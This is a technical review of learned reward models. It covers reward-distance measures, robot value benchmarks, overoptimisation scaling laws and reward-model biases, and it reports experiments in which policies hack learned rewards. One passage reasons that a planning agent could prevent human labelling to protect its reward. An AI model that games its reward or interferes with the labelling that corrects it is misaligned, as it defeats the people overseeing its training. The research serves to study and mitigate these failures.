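Michaud and colleagues blurred one region of the screen at a time and measured how much each network's output changed, to find out what the network relied on. The ball's position had the largest effect in Breakout, and the score display had the largest effect in Seaquest. The likely reason is that Seaquest updates the displayed score at the same step as the reward, so the network only has to detect that the digits have changed. Breakout updates the display one step later, too late for the network to use it.

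The team then removed the score from the screen and plotted the outputs again. The Breakout curve stayed the same, with 0 and 1 at the right times. The Seaquest curve became much noisier. To see whether this mattered, they trained policies for 10 million steps:

| Game | Score on screen | True return, trained on true reward | True return, trained on learned reward | Learned as share of true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
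| Breakout | Yes | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout | No | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest | Yes | 1,746.0 | 712.0 | 41% |
| Seaquest | No | 934.0 | 540.0 | 58% |

The policy trained on the noisy Seaquest reward reached 540, compared with 712 when the score was on screen. Some of that drop isn't due to the reward model, since removing the score also hid it from the policy, and even the policy trained on the true reward lost nearly half its return. In Breakout the reward curve looked right throughout, but policies trained on the learned reward reached less than 40% of the return achieved with the true reward. Each condition has only one figure, without a spread, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the results still show that a tidy curve doesn't guarantee a better policy than a messy one.

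Noise that doesn't depend on what the agent does causes limited damage, because it averages out and favours no particular behaviour. Michaud and colleagues point out that multiplying every output by a large constant changes the reward curve enormously but leaves the best policy the same, whereas a small change that swaps the ranking of the best and second-best states can change the policy completely. They suggest that tools for inspecting reward models need a measure of difference that accounts for these effects on the policy.

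### Measuring the distance between two reward functions

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2020) proposed the EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) distance, which compares two reward functions without training a policy. Scale, offset and potential shaping do not affect the distance.

The first stage replaces each reward function $R$ with a standard form:

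$$C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\, \bar m$$

Here $s$ is the state before a step, $a$ the action, $s'$ the state afterwards and $\gamma$ the discount factor. The function $m(x)$ is the average reward for leaving state $x$ with a random action and arriving in a state drawn independently at random, and $\bar m$ is the average of $m$ over random states. Shaping $R$ with a potential $\Phi$ adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the first term. The second term gains $-\gamma\Phi(s')$ and the third gains $+\Phi(s)$, which leaves only terms in the average potential of a random state. The last term cancels these.

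The second stage calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms over a chosen collection of steps, called the coverage distribution, and converts it to a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

This is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

Gleave and colleagues compared EPIC with a distance that applies the same formula to the total rewards of whole episodes. This episode-based distance summarises in one number a scatter plot of one reward's totals against the other's. It works if all episodes start in the same state and either end in the same state or continue indefinitely with discounting. If the starting state varies, shaping shifts the totals by different amounts in different episodes. In a task where an agent moves along a line, the episode-based distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.56, while EPIC correctly gave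 less than 0.001.

EPIC also detects differences that a trained policy might not show. The EPIC paper gives the example of a grid with a cliff beside the shortest path, where one reward function penalizes falling off the cliff and the other doesn't. If the agent always moves where it intends to, both lead to the same path. If it sometimes slips, the best policy for the function with the penalty keeps away from the edge. The EPIC distance between the two functions is 0.27.

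### Dependence on the recorded behaviour

EPIC is still a correlation, so its value depends on which steps are used to compute it. Gleave and colleagues demonstrated this with a reward called Mirage, which they designed for a task where an agent has to get round a wall to reach a goal. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. The table compares Mirage with two learned rewards, one from preference comparisons and one from AIRL, which learns from expert demonstrations. The last column shows the average true return of policies trained on each reward, over nine runs.

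| Reward | Distance, random play | Distance, expert play | Distance, mixture | True return of policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 |
| From preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| From demonstrations (AIRL, states only) | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

For the two learned rewards, EPIC gives similar distances whichever recordings it uses, and it correctly predicts which one trains the better policy. For Mirage, the random and expert recordings are both badly misleading, because they make it look closer to the true reward than the preference model, even though it trains the worst policy in the table. A random policy rarely gets round the wall to the false goal, and an expert does not need to go there. The mixture reveals the problem because it gets past the wall and then wanders.

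The same weakness hid the dropped cup among 1,000 steps. Gleave and colleagues recommend recordings that cover a wide range of plausible behaviour, and note that any method that treats the reward model as a black box can only make predictions about steps it has tested. The EPIC distances that Tien and colleagues measured also depended on which steps were tested.

EPIC comes with a guarantee, though a weak one. The policy that is best under the learned reward falls short of the truly best policy by at most

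$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert\,D}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\lVert R\rVert$ is the typical size of the true reward. $K$ is at least 1 and grows when either of the two policies takes steps that are rare in the coverage distribution. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 with a typical size close to 1, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and $K$ has its lowest possible value. The bound is then 1,600 times the distance, but no two policies can differ by more than 200 in any case. The distance would have to be below 0.125 before the bound ruled anything out, and in realistic tasks $K$ is much larger than 1. The useful part of the result is that the shortfall must shrink to zero as the distance does.

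### Two corrections to EPIC

The standard form creates a particular problem for learned rewards. Because it draws states independently, it uses rewards for steps that can't happen, such as a cup being on the table at one moment and in another room at the next. A hand-written reward function has an exact value for such a step, but a neural network hasn't been trained on anything like it. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC therefore evaluates learned rewards outside their training distribution, where their outputs are inaccurate. The distance can then reflect errors on steps that no policy could take. The paper's alternative, DARD, takes into account which steps the environment allows.

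The guarantee also needs correcting, because *STARC* (2023) proves that no measure built like EPIC is sound. Under a sound measure, if two rewards are close, following the wrong one loses little true reward compared with the difference between the best and worst policies.

A lottery shows how this can fail. Suppose that after each choice between left and right, a fair coin toss adds 100 to the reward for heads and subtracts 100 for tails. One reward function also adds 1 for going left and subtracts 1 for going right, and the other does the reverse. The coin makes no difference to what the agent should do, since the agent can't influence it. But it causes almost all the variation in both rewards, so they are highly correlated and the EPIC distance between the two functions is only 0.01. A policy trained on one would always make the wrong choice under the other. This doesn't contradict the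 guarantee of Gleave and colleagues, because their bound grows with the typical size of the rewards, which is about 100 here.

STARC avoids the problem by using the environment's actual dynamics to remove such differences before it compares the rewards. The experimenter therefore has to know the dynamics, and the result applies only to them. EPIC was designed to avoid both restrictions, so the better choice depends on whether the reward model has to work in more than one environment.

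### Removing shaping before plotting

A distance between two rewards measures how far apart they are but doesn't show at which step they differ. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) used potential shaping to make reward curves easier to read. They search for a potential that makes the shaped reward as simple as possible, then plot the shaped reward, which has the same best policy as the original.

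"Simple" can mean that most steps have a reward near 0, or that the reward changes little from one step to the next. The sparse version minimises the average of either $|r|$ or $\log(1+|r|)$. In the five-step walk, the absolute rewards add up to 1 whether they are spread evenly or concentrated at the goal. The values of $\log(1+|r|)$ add up to 0.91 for the even spread and 0.69 for the single spike, so minimising the logarithmic version would recover the original reward.

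Jenner and Gleave first tested the method on a 10-by-10 grid with a reward of 1 at a goal square. They disguised the reward by adding shaping based on the distance to the goal, the negative of that distance, or random numbers. The method recovered a reward close to the original each time. It also worked on a reward that favoured a particular path, even though that reward isn't sparse.

The method was much less successful with learned rewards on the grid. Rewards learned from preferences were still very noisy afterwards, with the goal only somewhat easier to see, and rewards learned from demonstrations were even further from the true reward. The results were better in mountain car, a standard control task, where the researchers plotted learned reward over five expert episodes. They trained one reward model on preferences that followed the true reward and another on preferences that followed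 a shaped version, to imitate people who already reward progress. The method simplified both curves, especially the shaped one, but left some noise.

Jenner and Gleave conclude that the noise left in the learned curves is probably real error, since shaping alone would have disappeared. When they shaped the true reward in the same task, the method removed simple kinds of shaping completely and greatly simplified a more complex one. An experimenter who has no true reward can draw the same inference, but the search for a potential may have failed, and two rewards with the same best policy can still differ greatly in how easy they are to learn from.

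### Reference curves for robots

Folding a towel has no game score to compare against, so in recent work on robots, people draw the reference curve. Most reward models for robots estimate progress or value instead of the reward at each step, so their curves correspond to cumulative reward, and a setback should make the curve fall.

In *VICTR* (2026), a paper on robot control, annotators mark progress against a fixed list of milestones for each task. With three milestones for the cup, lifting it would raise progress to 1/3 and moving it above the shelf would raise it to 2/3. If the robot drops the cup, the annotator lowers progress to the last milestone that still holds, which here means 0. *VICTR* spreads each change over about 2.5 seconds to avoid jumps, so the reference can't reveal timing errors much shorter than that. It then scores each model by its correlation with the reference and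 by Kendall's tau. As in any comparison of two mostly rising curves, a model that misses one short drop can still do well on both scores.

*Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) uses correlation with time only for clean successes. For recordings in which the robot fails and tries again, it checks whether the value falls and then rebounds around each annotated retry. A dip may be correct even during a successful attempt. In *WCM* (2026), the value curves for successes rise steadily in simulation, where a motion planner supplies almost ideal movements, but have dips for real robots, whose recordings include poor movements.

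Several teams have built benchmarks around such recordings. *World Value Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes 800 imperfect trajectories from several types of robot, with human labels on individual frames, and scores how well a model handles hesitation, among other things. If a model confuses elapsed time with progress, its estimate of progress would keep rising while the robot hesitates.

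*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduced a larger test with 2,792 trajectories from 35 tasks, 20 of them on real robots. Human operators steered the robots through successes, uncorrected errors, successful recoveries and failed recoveries. The team marked when each stage began and ended and whether the value should rise or fall in it, rather than drawing a full reference curve. This makes it possible to compare models whose values are on quite different scales.

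One test plays a successful recording forwards and then backwards. The score averages two rank correlations between the model's values and progress, which increases in the first half and decreases in the second. Another test uses tasks in which the robot returns to a similar-looking position after completing more of the work. For errors, the benchmark treats the largest fall in the model's value as the estimated start of the failure, and measures its distance from the true start as a share of the recording. The recovery test requires the correct trend at every stage. In a failed recovery, for example, the value must fall at the error, rise during the attempt to fix it and fall again once the attempt fails.

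The table shows some of the results. Robo-Dopamine saw one demonstration of each task, and the other models saw none.

| Model | Forward progress | Forwards and backwards | Recurring positions | Error in locating failure | Recovery test passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOPReward-32B | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 37% | 16% |
| Robometer-4B | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.02 | 30% | 25% |
| RoboFAC-7B | 0.20 | 0.37 | −0.25 | 36% | 34% |
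| Flora | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 25% | 27% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 30% | 33% |
| Robo-Dopamine-8B (2.0 preview) | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.19 | 28% | 39% |

TOPReward, which scores how likely a language model is to describe the task as complete, shows why testing only forward progress is not enough. If it scored about 0.94 on the forward half, as it did in the ordinary test, it must have scored around −0.4 on the backward half, so its value tended to keep rising while the robot undid its work. Its high score on recordings with recurring positions is therefore also doubtful, because progress in those recordings increases with time too. Robometer, which Liang and colleagues trained partly on reversed videos, handles reversal well but can't track progress when positions recur.

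No model did well on the recovery test or at locating failures. Guessing each trend by coin toss would pass the recovery test 17% of the time, and the best model passed 39%. Several models, including Flora and Robo-Dopamine, were better at raising their values during an attempted recovery than at lowering them after it had failed. A policy trained on such values could earn reward for attempting a repair whether or not it works. The best model located failures with an average error of about 25% of the recording's length, which is what always guessing the middle would give if failures were spread evenly.

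The estimated time of a failure can be wrong even when the curve drops at the right moment. In one recording, RoboFAC's value dropped close to the true start of the error, but it had dropped by more earlier, while the robot was working normally. The benchmark takes the largest drop as the start of the error, so its estimate was off by 45% of the recording's length. Someone looking at the whole curve would see both drops but would need the video to know which one marked the error.

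Learned reward curves probably lack dips in large part because of the training data. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, found that three leading reward models for robots all gave too much reward to behaviour that human evaluators would mark down, including unsafe contact, clumsy execution and shortcuts that only appear to complete the task. They argue that these models learn mainly from successful recordings and need many more examples of bad behaviour. The RoboValue results fit this explanation, since Flora was trained on failed and clumsy actions and located failures better than any other model in the table. But the models also differ in size, architecture and input, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

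## What happens when a policy is trained to maximise the learned reward

Training on a learned reward can turn a rare error into the policy's usual behaviour. Best-of-n sampling shows why, even without training. A language model writes n answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the answer with the highest score. A larger n selects more strongly for whatever the reward model scores highly.

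### Choosing the best of n answers

Suppose an answer's true reward and the reward model's error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learned reward is their sum. The table gives averages for the chosen answer.

| n | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

An answer can get the top score because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and here the two contribute equally. The error averages 0 over all answers but about 1.8 over answers picked as the highest-scoring of 100. The learned reward of the picked answers is therefore twice their true reward on average, but picking from more answers still gives the user a better one. Gao and colleagues prove that with normal distributions, the gain in true reward, as a share of the gain in learned reward,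 equals the variance of the true reward divided by the variance of the learned reward. If the errors had a standard deviation of 2, that share would be only a fifth, but true reward would still rise with the number of answers.

True reward can fall when the learned reward overestimates bad answers the most. For example, 98% of answers might have a true reward and a learned reward of 1, while the other 2% have a true reward of −5 and a learned reward of 3.

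| n | Chance of at least one bad answer | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1.04 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 18% | 1.37 | −0.10 |
| 100 | 87% | 2.7 | −4.2 |

Whenever one of the n answers is bad, the reward model ranks it first. A held-out test would barely show the problem. If the ordinary answers differed slightly in quality and the reward model ranked them correctly, it would misrank only pairs of one ordinary and one bad answer, which make up 4% of random pairs.

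In this example true reward falls from the start because the ordinary answers are all equally good. In practice some are usually better than others, so choosing among them can raise true reward. Suppose that 99.9% of answers have true rewards from a standard normal distribution, which the reward model scores exactly, and the other 0.1% have a true reward of −5 and a learned reward of 5. Average true reward then rises from 0 at n = 1 to 1.5 at n = 10 and 1.9 at n = 50, before falling to −2.0 at n = 1,000. Average learned reward keeps rising, reaching 4.4 at n = 1,000. Overoptimisation means optimising past the point where true reward stops rising, and reward hacking is behaviour that raises the learned reward while lowering the true reward.

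Whether true reward ever declines depends on how good the answers are at each level of learned reward. A larger n makes high learned rewards more likely, so it can't make the result worse on average if the average true reward of the starting model's answers never falls as their learned reward rises. This condition holds with independent normal errors, since answers with a learned reward of 3 average a true reward of 1.5, and those with a learned reward of 4 average 2. The condition fails when the answers that score 3 are much worse than those that score 1.

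An imperfect reward model doesn't always make true reward rise and then fall, although *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this pattern inevitable for a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-n. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a reward model that adds the same constant to every true reward is wrong about every answer but ranks them all correctly. He also explains that the 2025 analysis allows four outcomes, depending on the conditions: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, immediate decline, or a decline followed by improvement. The last could happen if a reward model overrates showy answers but gives the best answers even higher scores.

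The 2025 paper proposes hedging, which means putting less trust in very high scores. Its algorithm, HedgeTune, searches for the best setting of the selection method, such as the number of answers to sample. In the paper's experiments, HedgeTune reduced reward hacking with little extra computation.

### Errors with heavy tails

Developers often limit optimisation by penalising the KL divergence of the trained policy from the starting policy. This is the average of log(p/q) over the trained policy's answers, where p is an answer's probability under the trained policy and q is its probability under the starting policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

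*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that this penalty can fail if the reward model's errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Suppose the chance of an error above T is 1/T², and errors are unrelated to quality. An error above 10,000 then occurs in one answer in 100 million. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the starting policy gains at least 100 in average learned reward. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.13 nats, compared with 0.19 for choosing the better of two answers. A policy that gives answers with errors above a million once in 1,000 times gains at least 1,000, with a KL divergence of about 0.02 nats. Learned reward can therefore grow without limit while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero, and the answers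 are no better on average than before.

The same strategy is impractical when errors are normally distributed, because giving answers with errors above 10,000 just 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 500,000 nats. Kwa and colleagues show that with light-tailed errors, the best policies' true reward keeps rising as the penalty weakens. They measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error, but warn that future sources of reward may differ, because heavy tails are common in real data.

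Light tails don't stop a policy from exploiting errors that depend on quality. In the example with 2% bad answers, no learned reward exceeds 3, but a policy that maximises it will give only bad answers. Moving all of the policy's probability to those answers produces a KL divergence of 3.9 nats from the starting policy, the natural logarithm of 50. As Wahi notes, a small change in the policy can exploit an error close to the starting policy's normal behaviour.

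### New agents trained on a frozen reward model

To test their Atari reward models, Ibarz and colleagues took the one from the most successful run in each game, froze it so that it got no new labels, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. None of the new agents did significantly better than agents trained alongside their reward model, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier than one that is still changing. In three of the nine games, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent did much worse.

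A training curve plots reward over the course of training instead of along one trajectory. In these three games, the learned reward climbed while the game score collapsed, because the agents had found behaviour that got a high learned reward but a low game score. Anyone watching only the learned reward would have thought training was going very well.

The team added these three games to the usual set because they are hard to explore. Labels from one agent's play are likely to miss much of such a game, which may explain the failures, but the experiment doesn't test this. The published curves also show only one run per game.

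In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied what makes such failures worse. They trained a policy and a reward model together on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with a program providing the labels. They varied how long the policy trained between rounds of labelling, so that total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps, but kept the number of comparisons fixed. Then they froze the reward model and trained new policies on it, with 50 runs for each setting.

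Longer training improved the original policy but made the new policies worse. In one of the 8-million-step runs, the labelled clips came overwhelmingly from play with high true reward, while the clips from a 1-million-step run were spread much more evenly across low and high true reward. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward model in the longer run had too few labels for the stages between bad and good play. The original policy had already passed through those stages, but a new policy starts with random movements and needs the reward model to guide it through them.

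The errors were directly visible in a simpler environment with two rooms and a doorway, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. The original policies mostly stayed there, so the reward model had few labels from the outer room. Some networks gave squares in the outer room more reward than any square in the inner room. Some new policies trained on a single network did much better than the original policy, but almost as many did much worse, with a true return close to zero. Averaging five networks removed these failures. Training the original policy for longer did not make the failures significantly more common in simple environments of this kind, so the HalfCheetah result may not be general.

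A policy that behaves well is weak evidence that the reward model trained alongside it is accurate. Developers who want only that policy, in the environment where it was trained, can keep it and discard the reward model. But the reward model's accuracy matters if they want to reuse it with a different network or a stronger learning algorithm. Training a new policy on it is a useful test, provided there is some true reward to judge the result by.

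### How true reward rises and falls in language models

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured overoptimisation precisely enough to fit formulas to it. In each pair of answers, the gold model labelled the one it scored higher as the preferred answer, so the labels contained no noise. The researchers then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each reward model, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning without a KL penalty.

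They expressed the amount of optimisation as $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n sampling, they calculated the KL divergence as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. With the starting policy's average gold reward set to 0, the gold reward $R$ followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

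where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method. In both formulas, $\alpha$ determines the early gains and $\beta$ how quickly further optimisation erodes them. With best-of-n sampling, gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the gain has gone at 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold very close to the starting policy, because its slope there is infinite.

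The team chose these formulas by trial and error, so a good fit alone would be weak evidence for them. But they chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Larger reward models led to higher gold rewards and less overoptimisation, and the constants changed smoothly with size. Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, started from a higher gold reward and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This is weak evidence that a more capable policy is no better at exploiting a reward model, because the comparison covers only two policy sizes.

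Reinforcement learning moved the policy far further from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence, than best-of-n sampling did for the same gain. Best-of-n sampling chooses among the starting policy's outputs, while reinforcement learning builds each change on the previous one. The two methods looked much more alike when the team plotted gold reward against learned reward. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how much different methods have optimised.

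A KL penalty let the policy reach a higher learned reward at a given KL divergence, but not a higher gold reward, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the two constants to different kinds of error. Ordinary noise, as in the example with normal distributions, makes learned reward rise faster than gold reward but can't make gold reward fall. The paper suggests that the fall comes mainly from answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping.

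### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

Some methods train a language model directly on preference labels. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones. It uses the Bradley-Terry loss, but replaces the reward model's output with an implicit reward calculated from the policy itself:

$$\hat r(x, y) = c \,\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

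Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is that probability under the starting policy, and $c$ is a constant. A smaller $c$ lets the policy move further from the starting policy.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that overoptimisation occurs even when there is no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of the constant. They measured true reward by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

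With all three methods, this win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When the constant allowed large changes, the win rate was often highest after only a quarter of the training data. The smallest model got worse almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning and a quadratic in $d$, the shape of their best-of-n formula, both fitted the win rates well, so these results don't show which formula is better.

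Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to answers that the preference labels don't cover. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, the starting policy gives the first two equal probability, and the data contain one label preferring the first to the second and one preferring the second to the first. The DPO loss is lowest when the first two answers remain equally probable. This is true of a policy that gives them 50% each, but also of one that gives them 1% each and gives 98% to the third answer, which appears in neither label. In a toy task with a single preference label, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data.

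Among models of the same size, the implicit reward's accuracy at picking the preferred answer had no clear relation to policy quality, measured by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries.

### How much optimisation the labels can support

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean formula for its effect. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed one that combines the number of comparisons $M$ with a limit of $K$ nats on the KL divergence:

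$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

As in the limit for comparisons alone, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gold reward and $p$ is the share of answers relevant to a prompt. The gain grows roughly as the square root of $K$ or of $\log M$, whichever is smaller. A policy limited to 2 nats can gain at most two standard deviations, however many comparisons there are. Raising the limit to 8 nats doubles the possible gain, but only if there are enough comparisons.

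The formula suggests setting $K$ close to $\log(1 + 2pM)$. A lower limit leaves information in the labels unused, and a higher one allows changes beyond what the labels can inform. If every answer is relevant to every prompt, 600 comparisons support a limit of about 7 nats and 300,000 support about 13. If only 1% are relevant, the limits are 2.6 and 8.7. Since nobody knows $p$ in advance, the formula is more useful for deciding how much to raise the limit as the data grow than for choosing the initial limit. With plenty of data, ten times as many comparisons justify raising it by about 2.3 nats.

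Aouad and colleagues also prove that well-chosen comparisons and a suitable reward model can achieve a gain of the same order. Their formula describes the best achievable result, so it doesn't predict how far true reward will fall if training goes on too long.

Their experiments mainly tested the part that depends on $M$. For each reward model, they found the highest gold reward over values of n up to 8,192 and compared these peaks across datasets. The peaks grew along the predicted curve, though they followed it slightly less closely when noise changed about a third of the labels. They haven't yet tested the formula with human labels or by training a policy instead of selecting or reweighting answers.

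### Whether fresh labels solve the problem

The obvious remedy is to keep collecting labels while the policy trains. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. With continued labelling, the game score sometimes dropped while the learned reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy, but the score later recovered. They concluded that continued feedback is effective at preventing reward hacking in Atari games.

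Gao and colleagues estimated how much repeated retraining might help language models. Suppose the policy covers a distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold reward is

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both equal to 1, gold reward under a single reward model peaks at 1 when $d = 1$, and the gain is gone by $d = 2.7$. Four rounds, each with a new reward model, would give a gold reward of 3.8 at that distance. This is probably too optimistic, since it assumes that each new reward model is as accurate around the changed policy as the first was around the starting policy. The team calls for tests of the formula's assumptions and notes that it must break down with too many rounds.

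New labels help only if the reward model learns from them what people actually prefer. In experiments by Tien and colleagues, the policy still performed poorly after 50 rounds of new comparisons. The timing of the labels also matters. McKinney and colleagues found that longer training between rounds produced reward models that were worse at training new policies.

Continued labelling also works only if an exploit appears in the clips before it does serious harm. That is reasonable to expect of an agent that learns by trial and error, because it has to stumble on the exploit and repeat it many times before the behaviour becomes established. An agent that can plan might instead work out a sequence of actions that the reward model would score highly, and its first attempt could do irreversible damage before anyone labels it. Such an agent might also predict that new labels would reduce the learned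 reward of its plan, in which case it would score higher by preventing the labelling.

The Atari agents learned by trial and error, so their results neither support nor refute this argument. How strong the argument is depends on how reward models score behaviour far from their training data. A very robust reward model might give its highest scores only to behaviour that people would accept, or might penalise the steps an agent takes to interfere with labelling. But this would require much more of the model than predicting preferences between ordinary clips, because a planning agent could search for the plan that the model overrates most.

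### Retraining on the exploits that a policy found

A recent experiment shows how hard it can be to repair a language reward model with new data. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (October 2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter language model on clinical counselling and creative writing. The counselling reward model learned from clinical psychologists' preferences, and the writing reward model from readers' preferences between stories. The team measured true reward with a separate benchmark for each task.

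When the policy was trained on the learned reward alone, that reward kept rising, while the benchmark scores rose and then fell. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", compared with almost none at the start, and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. These patterns are faults only when they recur across many answers, which may be why comparisons of single answers didn't prevent them.

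The team's method, Dynalize, corrects the reward during training without changing the reward model. Every five steps, a large language model examines 32 recent answers with their scores, looks for undesirable patterns that the reward model seems to favour, and can write one new penalty. A smaller language model checks every answer against the current penalties, and each match reduces the reward by 0.5. The program drops a penalty once none of the sampled answers triggers it.

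| Task | Reward | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score | Learned reward late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling | With Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Creative writing | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Creative writing | With Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

With the penalties, the policy got a lower learned reward but did better on both benchmarks. Its final scores were still below its best ones, so the method greatly reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it. For counselling, the language model that wrote the penalties also judged the benchmark answers, which could have favoured Dynalize. But when a different model, Kimi-K3, judged them, the final score was still higher with the penalties (4.06) than without (3.54).

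Baldo and colleagues then tried to repair the counselling reward model itself. They built about 15,000 new pairs from answers to the same prompts. In each pair, the preferred answer triggered no penalty and had a high learned reward, while the rejected answer triggered at least one penalty. They added these pairs to the roughly 30,000 original examples, retrained the reward model and trained a new policy on it.

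The benchmark score again rose and then fell while the learned reward kept rising. Most of the penalties that Dynalize wrote in this run differed from the earlier ones, which suggests that the new policy was exploiting different errors. Accuracy on the reward model's test set was 78.48% before retraining and 78.61% after, so it did not show what the new data had changed or what errors remained.

This experiment tested a single repair, whereas the Atari experiments kept collecting labels during training. The new reward model stayed frozen while the new policy trained on it, and the new labels came from a language model's penalties instead of from people. Dynalize is closer to continued labelling because it updates its corrections as the policy changes, and it worked much better than training on the repaired reward model alone. The results favour correcting the reward throughout training over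 repairing it once, but the penalties can only target patterns that have already appeared in the policy's answers.

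## Disliked answers that language reward models score highly

Baldo and colleagues had to train their policy and examine its answers to discover that it habitually opened with "Okay". Researchers can also look for such errors without training a policy, by giving the reward model pairs of answers that differ in one respect and checking which scores higher.

When a program can check an answer, as with many mathematics problems, developers can reward correctness directly. Reward models trained on preferences still matter for tasks without such a check. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) mentions uses besides reinforcement learning, including choosing the best of several answers, filtering training data and automated red-teaming, which searches for prompts that make a model misbehave.

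The researchers measured errors in five reward models. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and share a training method but start from different language models: an 8-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models with 8 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. The fourth, from AllenAI, also starts from an 8-billion-parameter Llama. These four scored between 69.8% and 89.4% accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models. The fifth, an older OpenAssistant model that uses the DeBERTa network, scored 26.4%.

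### Long answers and padded answers

The best-known suspected cause of these high scores is answer length. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reported that learned rewards rose with answer length and that policies trained on them became wordy. Reward models still tend to give longer answers higher scores. On the answers in RewardBench 2, the correlation between length and learned reward was 0.61 for the DeBERTa model and between 0.27 and 0.47 for the other four.

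A reward model that scores longer answers higher isn't necessarily wrong, because a longer answer may explain a step that the reader needs, and raters who choose it for that reason are expressing a real preference. A correlation between length and reward can't distinguish this from a reward for extra words, so Fein and colleagues made answers that differed in length but not in correctness.

The researchers had a Llama model solve each problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, 100 times, and picked one right and one wrong solution to each. They then told the model to rewrite the right solution at two to three times the length, keeping the same answer. The wrong solutions averaged 184 words, the original right ones 171 and the padded ones 477. The table shows how often the original and padded right solutions each scored higher than the wrong one.

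| Reward model | Ordinary right solution | Padded right solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
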